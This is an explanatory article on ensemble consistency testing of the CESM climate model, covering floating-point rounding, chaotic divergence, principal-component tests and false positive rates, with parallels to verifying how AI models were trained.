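# Ensemble consistency testing of climate models, and what it offers verifiers of AI training

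## Why does a correct program give different results on a new machine?

Ensemble consistency testing is a statistical method for checking that a climate model still simulates the same climate after a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving it to a different computer. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues introduced it at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015). The Community Earth System Model (CESM) is a global climate simulator that had about 1.5 million lines of code at the time. It has separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land, sea ice, land ice and rivers, which exchange data as they run.

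To port a program is to move it to a new machine, software library or compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) without intending to change what it computes. Correct ports often fail the most obvious test, which is to run the same simulation in both places and check that the outputs are bit-for-bit identical, with every stored number agreeing down to the last binary digit. People who want to verify how someone trained an AI model face the same problem, and in both fields it starts with the way computers add numbers.

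### Rounding, and the order of a sum

Computers do most scientific arithmetic in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Nearly every operation rounds its exact result to the nearest number the format can hold. The IEEE 754 standard prescribes the result of each addition or multiplication, so a single addition gives the same answer on every machine that follows it. A chain of additions can still give different answers on different machines, because the rounding error at each step depends on the running total so far.

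Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example in FP16, a 16-bit format. Take the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Added from the left, the first two cancel exactly and the total is 1. Now start from the right. The sum of −65,504 and 1 should be −65,503, but FP16 has no such number: at that size its values lie 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0. Nothing has malfunctioned. In symbols, with ⊕ for floating-point addition,

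$$(a \oplus b) \oplus c \neq a \oplus (b \oplus c) \quad \text{in general.}$$

The effect is easy to see in FP16 because it keeps so few digits. Climate models mostly calculate with 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen decimal digits, and the difference is usually in the last digit or two.

The order in which a program adds numbers depends partly on the machine. An ordinary processor may add a long list from end to end, while a graphics processor (GPU) splits the list across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern specific to that hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Even on one machine, using a different number of processors can reorder the calculation, according to UCAR, the university consortium that manages NCAR, in its developer guide for CESM's predecessor. In a parallel program, the order can also vary from one run to the next.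 The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) attributes this to task scheduling, load balancing and multithreading, which all affect the order in which pieces of work finish.

The number of roundings can change too. Programs constantly compute a × b + c. A processor can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which does both operations and rounds once. For example, suppose a toy machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. With separate instructions, the machine rounds this to 5.61, subtracts 5.60 and gets 0.0100. With FMA, it subtracts from 5.6088 directly and gets 0.00880, which is exact. The two results usually differ by one unit in the last place, but the gap is larger here because the subtraction cancels the leading digits. Donaghy and colleagues note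 that compilers insert FMA opportunistically and make different choices for different hardware. A program may therefore use FMA even if the programmer never asked for it. Developers of CESM once spent weeks tracing suspicious results on a new machine to FMA.

Some differences come from the hardware itself. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two four-element vectors on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 0.002, but while the A100 returned 0.0020, the newer L40S returned 0, because their matrix units accumulate the products differently. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers (subnormals) as zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Random number generators also differ, so one seed produces three different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

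Differences that appear after a recompilation are not always harmless. *Multi-Level Analysis of Compiler-Induced Variability and Performance Tradeoffs* (Bentley, Briggs and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the developers of Laghos, a simulator of compressible gas, asked IBM's compiler for stronger optimisation, a measure of total energy moved from 129,664.9 to 144,174.9 in a single iteration. That is a change of 11.2%, where one would expect around a hundred-millionth of a percent. The density of the gas also went negative. The program ran 2.4 times faster, which is why people keep using these settings. Faster code doesn't always change the output, though. Of 19 example programs from another code library, MFEM, 14 ran fastest under a compilation that left every bit unchanged. So a developer who sees different digits after a port can't tell from that alone whether they come from rounding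 or from a real fault that happened to arrive with the new compiler.

### From the last digit to different weather

In many programs rounding differences stay small, so a tester can set a tolerance and accept the new result if it agrees with the old one to, say, ten digits. This does not work for a simulated atmosphere.

Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, ran CESM's atmosphere model twice with identical settings, except that one run began with a perturbation of order 10⁻¹⁴ in the temperature field, a deliberate change near the size of a rounding error. They compared the global average of each output variable at every time step, which covers half an hour of simulated time. Most variables differed from the start. By step 10, five simulated hours in, nearly all of them agreed to only a few significant figures, so the disturbance had grown by roughly ten powers of ten.

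This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the defining feature of chaotic systems. A small difference in today's wind changes where air and moisture go, which makes tomorrow's difference larger, and so on until the difference is as large as ordinary variations in the weather. The program itself can make differences grow faster. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* that climate models use simplified formulas, called parameterizations, to represent processes too small for their grid, such as clouds and turbulence, and that some of these formulas switch on when a quantity crosses a threshold. A difference in the sixteenth digit can put one run just over a threshold and the other just under it, after which the two runs execute different branches of the code.

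The difference between two runs eventually stops growing, once they are as far apart as two arbitrary weather patterns for that season. On a given simulated day, one run might have a storm over Iceland and the other clear sky, but both still have the same sun, oceans, mountains and equations. Averaged over enough years, they should show the same mean temperature, rainfall belts and frequency of storms. Baker and colleagues rely on this when they write that perturbed runs diverge rapidly while their statistical properties stay the same. A faithful port therefore has to preserve the climate, which is the distribution of possible weather paths, but doesn't have to reproduce a particular path.

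Bit-for-bit comparison checks whether two runs produce identical numbers. A match is conclusive, and modellers still use the test wherever they can. CESM should reproduce its results exactly on the same machine with the same number of processors, and UCAR's porting instructions for version 1.1 tell users to confirm this with two one-year runs on the new system. But a mismatch reveals almost nothing about its cause. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the innocent causes: a new architecture, a different software library or compiler version, or a mathematically equivalent rewriting of the source code. A bug also causes a mismatch, and chaos makes it harder to detect, since after a few simulated days rounding alone has made the runs thoroughly different.

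### Checking a port before 2015

Climate modellers first tried to catch errors before chaos could hide them. UCAR's developer guide defined port validation as verifying that two otherwise identical simulations differ only because of machine roundoff, and took its method from a 1997 paper by James Rosinski and David Williamson. UCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM*, which covers an older NCAR atmosphere model, states that runs on the old and new machines should diverge no faster than two runs on the old, trusted machine when one starts from a minimal perturbation.

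In practice this took three runs of two simulated days each. Under UCAR's instructions, a test run passed if its difference from the control did not "substantially exceed" the growth of the perturbation, a phrase UCAR said it could not define more precisely. The test was still useful because bad ports tended to fail by many orders of magnitude within a few time steps. The developer guide shows two such failures, one where somebody had accidentally changed the default greenhouse gas concentration and one with a diffusion coefficient 15% too high. It also shows a bad port that passed, in which the developers had deliberately lowered a mixing coefficient in the ocean. The ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once a simulated day, and by the first exchange rounding differences in the atmosphere had already levelled off and were large enough to hide the error.

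The method stopped working with the fifth version of the atmosphere model, CAM5. Baker and colleagues report that CAM5's parameterizations amplify small input differences so strongly that even a harmless change pushes the results past the old tolerances within the first few time steps.

Modellers compared the simulated climates instead. According to Baker and colleagues, they tested a new machine by running a simulation of several hundred years, typically 400, comparing its data with the same simulation from a trusted machine, and giving the results to a senior climate scientist for approval. Baker and colleagues call this procedure informal, "not overly rigorous" and largely subjective. It was also slow, because simulated years have to run one after another, each starting where the last ended. Baker and colleagues say that a one-year run takes a couple of hours on somewhat under a thousand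 processor cores, so 400 years take about a month of uninterrupted computing. That was the time for one port, and the same question came up again with each new compiler version or optimisation that altered the bits.

Outside users relied on less extensive checks. The instructions for CESM 1.1 recommended running the model for 20 to 30 years and comparing the results with diagnostic plots from a control simulation, and they left users responsible for their own scientific validation. For the ocean component, UCAR's *Port Validation & Model Verification* supplied a ten-year control run and said the user's machine should produce "the same climate", but that instruction gave no numerical criterion. UCAR's *Port Validation*, the sea-ice page, described deciding what counts as roundoff as "somewhat difficult and subjective" and said no automated tools existed.

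The long run rightly examines statistics, but nobody could say how often the procedure would reject a good machine or accept a bad one. Two experts might also disagree about the same plots. In its current porting guide for CESM, ESMCI instead calls for an ensemble consistency test, which compares three short runs on the new machine with many perturbed runs of the accepted version.

### The vocabulary of hypothesis tests

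The test starts with a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the tester keeps until the data make it implausible. For a port, Price-Broncucia and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the new configuration and the reference configuration produce runs from the same distribution. The tester rejects this hypothesis, and fails the port, if the new runs give results that runs of the accepted version seldom produce.

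The tester chooses how seldom faithful runs fail, but making those failures rarer also lets more buggy runs pass. Suppose that a variable's global mean follows a bell curve across many accepted runs, and that the tester fails any run more than two standard deviations from the centre. About 5% of faithful runs will then fail by chance. This share is the false positive rate. Suppose also that a certain bug shifts the global mean by three standard deviations. About 84% of runs with that bug will fail. This probability of catching a computation that really did change is the test's sensitivity to that bug.

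Widening the limit to three standard deviations reduces the false positive rate to about 0.3%, but it also reduces the sensitivity to 50%. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the error. With the original limit, a program with a bug that shifts the variable by only half a standard deviation fails about 7% of the time, hardly more often than a program with no bug. To reduce false positives and increase sensitivity together, the tester needs more runs or a better choice of what to measure.

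A pass therefore means that the test detected no difference in these runs, which doesn't prove that the port is correct. A failure shows only that the two configurations differ. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that the test cannot determine which one is right, and the new one may well approximate the physics better.

### The same problem in AI training

A program trains a neural network by repeating one step many times. In each step, it feeds a batch of data through the network and calculates how the error would change with each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. A procedure called the optimiser then uses the results to adjust the weights slightly. From time to time, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimiser's state.

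Suppose the party that trained a model (the trainer) claims to have used certain data and a certain recipe, and another party (the verifier) wants to check. The natural approach is to re-execute the training by loading a checkpoint, repeating the steps that supposedly followed, and seeing whether they lead to the claimed result. Repeating only short segments keeps the amount of computation manageable. The developers of OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model built for auditing, published a checkpoint every 100 steps so that outsiders could replay single steps.

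A verifier can avoid some mismatches by drawing the same random numbers and using the same data in the same order, which conventional data loaders do not guarantee once the number of machines changes. Rounding can still cause a mismatch. In the main phase of OPEN-1B's training, each step added up gradients (the error's rate of change with respect to each weight) from 288 small batches, about 4.7 million tokens, or word fragments, in all. The full cluster had 48 GPUs, and a verifier with a single GPU of another make would ordinarily add those numbers in a different order and finish with slightly different weights, even if the trainer had told the truth. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by forcing every operation into a fixed order, which was roughly five times slower, but ordinary training runs do not do this. The gap can widen over further steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity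 on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes the sensitivity of deep learning to the order of sums as sometimes extreme.

*SciCheck* (2026), a proposed framework for verifying training, distinguishes two situations that resemble weather and climate. Whole runs from different random weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare with. A few optimiser steps from a fixed checkpoint, with a fixed sequence of data, are repeatable except for floating-point noise. The terms used to check a ported climate model apply almost unchanged. The null hypothesis is that the trainer did what they claim and rounding explains the difference in results. A false positive is an accusation against an honest trainer, and sensitivity is the chance of detecting that someone left out data, added some, or skipped steps.

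Badash and colleagues argue that nobody has shown it is safe to treat small gaps as harmless when a provider may be dishonest, because the provider could deliberately keep a harmful change small enough to pass for rounding. The climate modellers never had to allow for this, since the differences a new supercomputer introduces are not deliberate.

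## How does the ensemble consistency test reach a verdict?

The ensemble consistency test checks whether a ported climate model's output can be statistically distinguished from the accepted version's. Hammerling (2023), who helped to develop the test, points out in her talk *Contained Chaos* that nobody has a clear definition of a "climate-changing" difference, so nobody can calculate whether the ported model still simulates the same climate. She and her colleagues therefore chose the narrower statistical question. To answer it, they measure how much the accepted version's output varies when nothing is wrong, using a reference ensemble, a large set of runs of the accepted configuration that differ only in their perturbations.

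### The reference ensemble

Baker and colleagues built their ensemble on Yellowstone, then NCAR's supercomputer, with an Intel compiler at a moderate optimisation setting. They ran CESM 151 times for one simulated year each, and the runs differed only in a random perturbation of order 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperature field. The atmosphere and land models were active, while the ocean came from a data file and the sea ice followed a prescribed pattern. The team started with the atmosphere because changes spread through it faster than through the ocean, ice or land, and because its output is so varied.

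Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a year is too short to establish a climate, but they need only the spread of one-year averages across runs. Milroy and colleagues recall that even one-year runs met with scepticism at first, in a field used to comparing simulations of centuries.

The test has 120 output variables, so the ensemble must contain more than 120 runs. With only 100 runs, the data could vary in at most 99 independent directions, and the ensemble would have no spread along the other 21. Any new run that differed at all along one of those 21 directions would be infinitely many standard deviations from the ensemble mean, even if it was faithful.

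### Reducing a run to 120 numbers

By default, this version of the atmosphere model wrote out 134 variables. Baker and colleagues dropped 14 of them because they duplicated others or, like the fraction of the surface covered by land, never varied between runs. Of the remaining 120, 78 are maps and 42 are three-dimensional fields. The grid had 48,602 columns and 30 levels, so the annual averages from a single run come to about 65 million numbers.

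The test keeps one number per variable, its average over the whole grid. If $x_{ijm}$ is the annual average of variable $j$ at grid point $i$ in run $m$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that point (larger for larger grid cells), the global mean is

$$\bar{x}_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_{ijm}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The variables have very different units and sizes, so the software then standardises them. It subtracts the mean of each variable across the ensemble, $\mu_j$, and divides by its standard deviation across the ensemble, $\sigma_j$:

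$$v_{jm} = \frac{\bar{x}_{jm} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

A value of 1.5 now means one and a half standard deviations above the ensemble's average, whether the variable is pressure or dust concentration.

Averaging over the globe discards all information about where things happen. If a fault moved rain from one ocean to another without changing the total, global mean rainfall would stay the same. Price-Broncucia and colleagues report that in the atmosphere it seems very hard to produce such a change without contriving it, because realistic changes also shift some of the means. It did happen in CESM's ocean model, which has far fewer output variables, so the ocean has a separate test that compares individual grid points. Averaging also makes "two standard deviations" a meaningful limit, because by the central limit theorem an average over something like a million grid points tends to follow a bell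 curve across the ensemble, even if the individual values do not.

### Why the test uses principal components

Many of the 120 variables measure nearly the same thing. Baker and colleagues found that 52 of them were highly correlated in their global means. If a faithful run happens to be a little warm, many temperature variables will be high together. Counting how many of the run's values fall more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average would therefore treat one coincidence as many, and Baker and colleagues could not set a false positive rate using such a count.

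Checking variables one at a time can also miss faults. Price-Broncucia and colleagues give the example of a run with high rainfall and no clouds. Either might be normal by itself, but the combination would be very unusual.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the test has only two variables, rainfall and cloud cover, with a correlation of 0.95 across the reference ensemble. In a new run, rainfall is 1.5 standard deviations above average and cloud cover is 1.5 below. About 13% of faithful runs are at least that far out on any one variable, so both values pass easily. The correlation shows up in the covariance matrix of the two standardised variables,

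$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 1.95 and 0.05. These are the two principal components, and here they have a simple meaning. One is the sum of rainfall and cloud cover (divided by √2), and the other is their difference. The eigenvalues are the variances of the two components across the ensemble. The accepted runs vary a great deal in the sum, with a standard deviation of √1.95 ≈ 1.40, and very little in the difference, with a standard deviation of √0.05 ≈ 0.224, because rainfall and cloud cover nearly always rise and fall together. The new run's scores are

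$$s_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1.5 + (-1.5)}{\sqrt{2}} = 0, \qquad s_{\text{difference}} = \frac{1.5 - (-1.5)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.12.$$

The run is average on the sum, but on the difference it lies 2.12 / 0.224 ≈ 9.5 standard deviations from the mean. A run with both variables at +1.5 would be 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on the sum and average on the difference. The two runs look equally ordinary if you check each variable separately, but the components distinguish them. Hammerling describes this as picking up the "correctness" of relationships between variables, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance which variables are related.

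With 120 variables the calculation is the same. The software puts the standardised values of the ensemble into a matrix $V$ with one row per variable and one column per run, and computes

$$K = \frac{1}{N-1}\, V V^{\mathsf T} = P \Lambda P^{\mathsf T}, \qquad S = P^{\mathsf T} V,$$

where $N = 151$ is the number of runs. Each column of $P$ is a set of loadings, which specify how much of each variable goes into one component. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the components' variances, from largest to smallest, and $S$ contains the score of every run on every component. Across the ensemble the scores are uncorrelated and average zero, so the spread of component $k$ comes down to one number, its standard deviation $\sigma_{S_k} = \sqrt{\lambda_k}$.

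In Baker and colleagues' ensemble, the largest component accounted for about 21% of the total variance and the next for about 17%. Baker and colleagues kept 50 components, rather than only the few largest as analysts often do, because the components with the most natural variation are not necessarily the ones that an error disturbs. In the rainfall example, the fault appeared on a component with only 2.5% of the variance. They didn't keep all 120 because every extra component gives a faithful run another chance to land outside the limits by luck, and their trials indicated that 50 were enough to detect errors. The drawback is that the 70 discarded components include the tightest relationships in the data.

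### Three new runs and a count

To test a port, the user makes three one-year runs on the new machine, each with a perturbation chosen at random from those in the ensemble. The software reduces each run to global means and standardises them with $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the reference ensemble. If it used the average of the new runs instead, it would subtract away the very shift that the test is supposed to find. It then applies the reference ensemble's loadings to the standardised values $\tilde{v}$ and marks a component as failed for that run if the score is more than two standard deviations from zero:

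$$\tilde{s} = P^{\mathsf T}\tilde{v}, \qquad |\tilde{s}_k| > 2\,\sigma_{S_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 50.$$

The range from $-2\sigma_{S_k}$ to $+2\sigma_{S_k}$ is the acceptance region for component $k$.

A bell curve has nearly 5% of its values outside this range, so even a faithful run will fail two or so of the 50 components by chance. What counts is whether the same components fail repeatedly. The port fails the test if at least three components each lie outside their acceptance regions in at least two of the three runs. Milroy and colleagues write the rule in terms of sets. If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the sets of components that the three runs fail, the port fails when

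$$\left|\,(A_1 \cap A_2) \cup (A_1 \cap A_3) \cup (A_2 \cap A_3)\,\right| \geq 3.$$

For example, suppose run 1 fails components 4, 17, 31 and 40, run 2 fails 4, 17 and 22, and run 3 fails 9 and 31. Components 4, 17 and 31 each fail twice, so the port fails. If run 3 had stayed inside the limits on component 31, only two components would have failed twice and the port would pass, even with eight scores out of range. Chance failures are usually scattered over different components, whereas a changed computation tends to shift every run in the same direction, which makes the same components fail in several runs.

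Baker and colleagues chose this combination of settings after simulating many alternatives, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.5%. They made the test lenient in case the ensemble lacked some of the variation they would want to accept.

The rule counts failed components without regard to how far out they are. A score 9.5 standard deviations out counts the same as one 2.1 standard deviations out, and a fault that disturbed only one or two components would pass, however large the disturbance. The rainfall example could never fail the complete test because it has only two components. Missing such narrow faults seems a reasonable risk in an atmosphere model, where so many outputs depend on one another. Each of the altered model settings that Baker and colleagues' test detected had disturbed at least nine components. The rule would have the same limitation in other kinds of program, so anyone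 who applies it to one would have to check that faults there spread as widely.

### Nine time steps instead of a year

Milroy and colleagues wondered, largely out of curiosity, whether the same method would work after only a few time steps. Most people in the field thought it wouldn't, because CAM5 amplifies small differences rapidly, which had already undermined the older port test that also relied on the first steps of a run.

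The older test compared the growth of differences with the size of machine rounding, which is fixed. The ensemble test compares new runs at a given step with accepted runs at the same step, so fast growth is not a problem as long as it is equally fast in both. The software also standardises each variable by its own spread at that step, so it doesn't matter that some variables diverge much faster than others.

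If the accepted runs have drifted too far apart, their spread hides the effect of a bug, and if they have hardly separated, the test will fail ports over trivial differences. To find a suitable time to compare runs, Milroy and colleagues ran one unperturbed and 30 perturbed simulations for 45 time steps and tracked how far their global means diverged. By about the ninth step, 4.5 simulated hours in, the spread in most variables was measurable but still limited.

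After nine steps, rounding differences have had little time to grow from the last digits, whereas a wrong coefficient has acted at full strength since the model first used it. The accepted runs are still close together compared with ordinary differences in the weather, so even a modest systematic shift can be many standard deviations wide. This works only if the fault reaches the atmosphere's output within those few hours, and a seasonal or slowly spreading effect may not.

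Milroy and colleagues also had a practical reason for choosing step nine. The model calculates some variables only intermittently, and in their first experiment, which stopped at step 10, step nine was the last at which it calculated them. Continuing to step 45 would have added little to the running time, since such short runs spend most of their time starting the model and writing files. But they expected no gain in accuracy from the extra steps, and saw an advantage in recording the model's state before feedbacks could obscure the effect of a change.

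The ultra-fast test uses instantaneous values from step nine of the model run instead of annual averages. Like the one-year test, it averages over the globe, but it doesn't average over time, which makes it more sensitive to small or local effects. In Milroy and colleagues' version of the model, the one-year test had 117 usable variables. The ultra-fast test uses 108 of them, leaving out nine aerosol variables that stayed constant through step 45.

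Milroy and colleagues expected snapshots to need a larger ensemble than annual averages, so they determined the size by resampling. They made 801 nine-step runs of the accepted configuration. For each candidate size from 100 to 750, they drew an ensemble at random, calculated its components, and then drew 30 of the leftover runs to represent a port. They tested all 4,060 possible sets of three runs from those 30. The share of these tests that fail is the exhaustive failure rate, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. They repeated this for 100 ensembles of each size and 100 sets of 30 runs per ensemble, which gave 10,000 rates per size. Since all the runs came from the same configuration, every failure was a false positive. The smallest ensemble with a median rate below 0.5% and little scatter had 350 members.

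A nine-step run takes about one-seventieth of the computing time of a one-year run. Hammerling reports that it takes about a minute and a half on NCAR's machine. The whole ensemble of 350 runs therefore takes about as much computing time as five one-year runs.

| | One-year test | Ultra-fast test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each run | 12 simulated months | 9 time steps (4.5 simulated hours) |
| Value at each grid point | Annual average | Instantaneous value at step nine |
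| Output variables | 120 | 108 |
| Runs in the reference ensemble | 151 | 350 |
| Components tested | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptance region | Within 2 standard deviations | Within 2 standard deviations |
| New runs | 3 | 3 |
| Condition for failure | At least 3 components out in at least 2 runs | At least 3 components out in at least 2 runs |
| Relative cost of one run | About 70 | 1 |

ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)* recommends the same two ensemble sizes. Newer versions of the model have many more variables, and the default ensemble size is now 1,800, according to pyCECT's *pyEnsSum*, which documents the program that summarises the ensemble.

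The instructions for pyCECT, the Python software that carries out the comparison, advise users to start with the ultra-fast test and run the one-year test only after an unexpected failure. According to Milroy and colleagues, a failure on the one-year test as well confirms the problem, while a pass means either that the change affects small-scale behaviour without altering the average climate or that its effects will take more than a year to show clearly. The user can't tell these two cases apart from the test results alone and has to understand what the change does.

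### What the verdict covers

The test can't determine which version is right, so a port that reproduces a bug in the accepted version will pass, and a port that corrects it may well fail. Baker and colleagues say they can never be absolutely sure that their ensemble captures every pattern of variation that belongs to the same climate. Their confidence in it comes partly from the experience of CESM's climate scientists and partly from trials with changes they expected to pass or fail.

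A pass applies only to the quantities tested, which are global means of the atmosphere model's output. Baker and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee that the ocean or ice models would also pass. The land model is a partial exception, because it exchanges data with the atmosphere model every 30 simulated minutes. Milroy and colleagues found that both versions of the test detected substantial changes to the land model.

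Not every failure matters to a climate scientist. Baker and colleagues note that the components may reveal a real difference in the pattern of variation that is unimportant for the climate, since climate involves more than one year and depends on where things happen as well as on global totals. A failure also doesn't show what caused it. The software lists the components that each run failed and, by default, prints the variables whose global means fell outside the ensemble's distribution, but it can't identify the line of code responsible. CESM's user instructions, *Python Tools*, say only that a failure "could indicate a systems configuration issue". Hammerling calls finding the root cause the much harder open problem.

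Hammerling also lists the conditions under which the method should work for other programs. It must be reasonable to treat the output as random, the averages must capture the effects of interest, the program must have many output variables, and the tester must be able to do enough runs to estimate the covariance matrix fairly closely.

### Built once, used by everyone

Those runs are practical because CESM's developers do not repeat them for every port. They reduce each ensemble to a summary file that contains the global means of its members, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, the loadings $P$ and the standard deviations of the scores. For the one-year test, the file contains about 33,000 numbers, and nobody needs the raw output of the 151 runs again. Baker and colleagues report that producing the file took about 20 minutes on 42 processor cores, or less than a minute without some optional statistics.

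CESM's software engineers generate a new ensemble when they release a version with a scientific change that alters the simulated climate, and they include the ensemble's summary file with the model. Such releases came several times a year on average when Baker and colleagues wrote. A user who has just installed CESM on a new machine runs a script that makes the three test runs, then compares them with the file, which requires no expertise in climate science. According to ESMCI, the test runs must have the same grid resolution and active components as the ensemble. Users who don't want to install the comparison software can upload their three output files to a web page, which lists an expected wait of 6 to 10 minutes or more.

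The one-year test takes 151 simulated years for the ensemble and then three for each port, whereas the old procedure typically took 400 for each port. All the runs are independent, so a large enough machine can do them at the same time. With the ultra-fast test, the three runs for a port take about as much computing as 16 days of a longer simulation. The developers could make the ensemble larger as the model grew because they do the extra computing only once, and a user still makes only three short runs.

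The test depends on trust in whoever builds the ensemble. If the ensemble's spread is too wide, the acceptance regions will be too wide, and faulty programs will pass. A climate modeller has no reason to suspect NCAR of inflating the spread, but in a check of AI training, a trainer who supplied the reference runs might have an incentive to do so. A verifier who refused to rely on those runs would have to pay for their own ensemble.

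## How often does the test fail a faithful run?

Baker and colleagues used simulations to tune the ensemble consistency test so that it would fail about 0.5% of faithful ports. Price-Broncucia and colleagues calculate this failure rate from the test's pass/fail rule, which makes it easier to see what the rate depends on. Hammerling describes an equivalent calculation in her talk.

### From a single score to a verdict

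Suppose that a new run really does behave like the accepted configuration, and that its score on a component follows a bell curve whose standard deviation the tester knows exactly. The probability that the score lies more than $m$ standard deviations from the mean is

$$r = 2\,\Phi(-m),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$, and the factor of 2 covers the two tails. With the usual limit of $m = 2$, $r$ is 4.55%.

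A component counts against the port only if it fails in two or three of the three runs. There are three ways to choose which two runs fail, so the probability is

$$p = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3 \approx 0.60\%.$$

The port fails if this happens to three or more of the $N$ components. It is easiest to add up the probabilities that it happens to none, one or two of them, and subtract the total from 1:

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

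With 50 components, the chance that none fails twice is 73.9%, that exactly one does is 22.4%, and that exactly two do is 3.3%. The chance that three or more do is about 0.35% (Hammerling gives 0.3466%). The test rejects so few faithful ports mostly because a component must fail twice to count. A tester who made only one run and still rejected a port when three components failed would reject about 40% of faithful ports.

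The rate rises quickly with the number of components, because the rule requires three components to fail by chance and a larger set contains many more groups of three. There are 2,600 ways to choose three components from 26, but 357,760 ways to choose three from 130.

| Components | Limit (standard deviations) | One component fails one run | One component fails at least two of three runs | A faithful port fails |
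|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 2 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 0.35% |
| 130 | 2 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 4.4% |
| 130 | 2.24 | 2.51% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

This became a practical problem for CESM. Between the version 1.3 series and version 2.3, the atmosphere model's usable output variables grew from 108 to 275, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that they now needed 130 components to describe the output. With the old limit of two standard deviations, about one faithful port in 22 would have failed. The team therefore chose a limit of 2.24 standard deviations, for which the formula gives a failure rate of 0.2%. They aimed below 0.5% because they expected the real rate to be higher than the formula's.

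They could instead have required more components to fail. With the limit still at 2, requiring four components gives a rate of about 0.8%, and requiring five gives about 0.1%. But a tester can change the number of components only in whole steps, and can set the limit to any value. Widening the limit reduces sensitivity a little. If a fault shifts a component by three standard deviations, the chance that the component fails at least two of three runs drops from 93% to 87%.

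### Why the formula is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that every score follows a bell curve, that the scores are independent of one another, and that the tester knows their variances.

The first assumption is roughly true of global averages, though a few output variables don't quite follow a bell curve. Independence isn't guaranteed either. Principal components are uncorrelated across the reference ensemble by construction, but uncorrelated scores are independent only if they also follow a joint bell curve. A new run's scores may not even be exactly uncorrelated, because the tester estimated the components from a limited number of other runs. The third assumption causes most of the problems, and it is never true, again because the tester's estimates come from a limited number of runs.

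The rule magnifies small errors in the rate at which faithful runs leave each acceptance region. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 4.55%, the false positive rate with 50 components would rise from 0.35% to nearly 1%.

The errors in the estimated variances are also partly systematic. Principal component analysis finds the combination of variables that varies most in the ensemble. With many combinations available, this tends to be one that happened to vary unusually much in those particular runs, so the largest variance is overestimated. The smallest variances are underestimated because their combinations happened to vary unusually little. The variances also have a fixed total, because the software scales each variable to a variance of 1, so any excess in the large components reduces the small ones.

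Price-Broncucia and colleagues give a formula for this bias that goes back to the statistician D. N. Lawley in 1956. If $\lambda_i$ is the true variance of component $i$ and $l_i$ is its estimate from $n$ runs, then on average

$$E(l_i) \approx \lambda_i\left[1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\right].$$

The estimate is too high for the largest component, where every difference $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$ is positive, and too low for the smallest, where every difference is negative. The correction is proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the ensemble halves it.

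An invented example has 50 components, with true variances in the ratio 50 : 49 : 48 and so on down to 1, and an ensemble of 1,000 runs. By this formula, the ensemble overestimates the largest variance by about 17% on average and underestimates the smallest by about 5%. A limit set at two estimated standard deviations is therefore at 2.17 true standard deviations for the largest component and 1.95 for the smallest. Faithful runs fall outside the limit about 3.0% of the time on the largest component and about 5.2% of the time on the smallest, instead of 4.55% on both.

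That is tolerable, but small ensembles do much worse. If an estimated variance is 30% too low, the limit is really at 1.67 standard deviations, and a faithful run falls outside it 9.4% of the time. The chance that at least two of three faithful runs fall outside it is 2.5%, four times the intended 0.6%.

It would be convenient if the two errors cancelled, but they affect different components. A fault that shows up mainly in a large component can slip through its widened acceptance region, while the narrowed regions of the small components produce false alarms. A tester with too small an ensemble can therefore get more of both mistakes. Price-Broncucia and colleagues checked this with faithful runs of MPAS-A, another global atmosphere model, and report in a chart caption that the later, smaller components failed more often. (Their main text has the relationship the other way round, but the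 caption is the version that fits the theory.)

Molinari, Milroy and Hammerling (2018), in *A Statistical Investigation of the CESM Ensemble Consistency Testing Framework*, found the same weakness in both CESM output and simulated data, where smaller ensembles raised the false positive rate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues address it by using more runs. They also considered other ways of estimating the variances, but these reduced the bias in the estimates only on average and made individual estimates unacceptably uncertain. Hammerling's talk compares the ordinary estimates with three alternatives at ensemble sizes from 150 to 2,000 runs. One of them, thresholding, treats weak correlations between variables as probable noise and sets them to zero. Molinari, Milroy and Hammerling (2024) develop it in the second part of their investigation. Hammerling also considers the bias only moderately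 important in practice once the ensemble is large enough.

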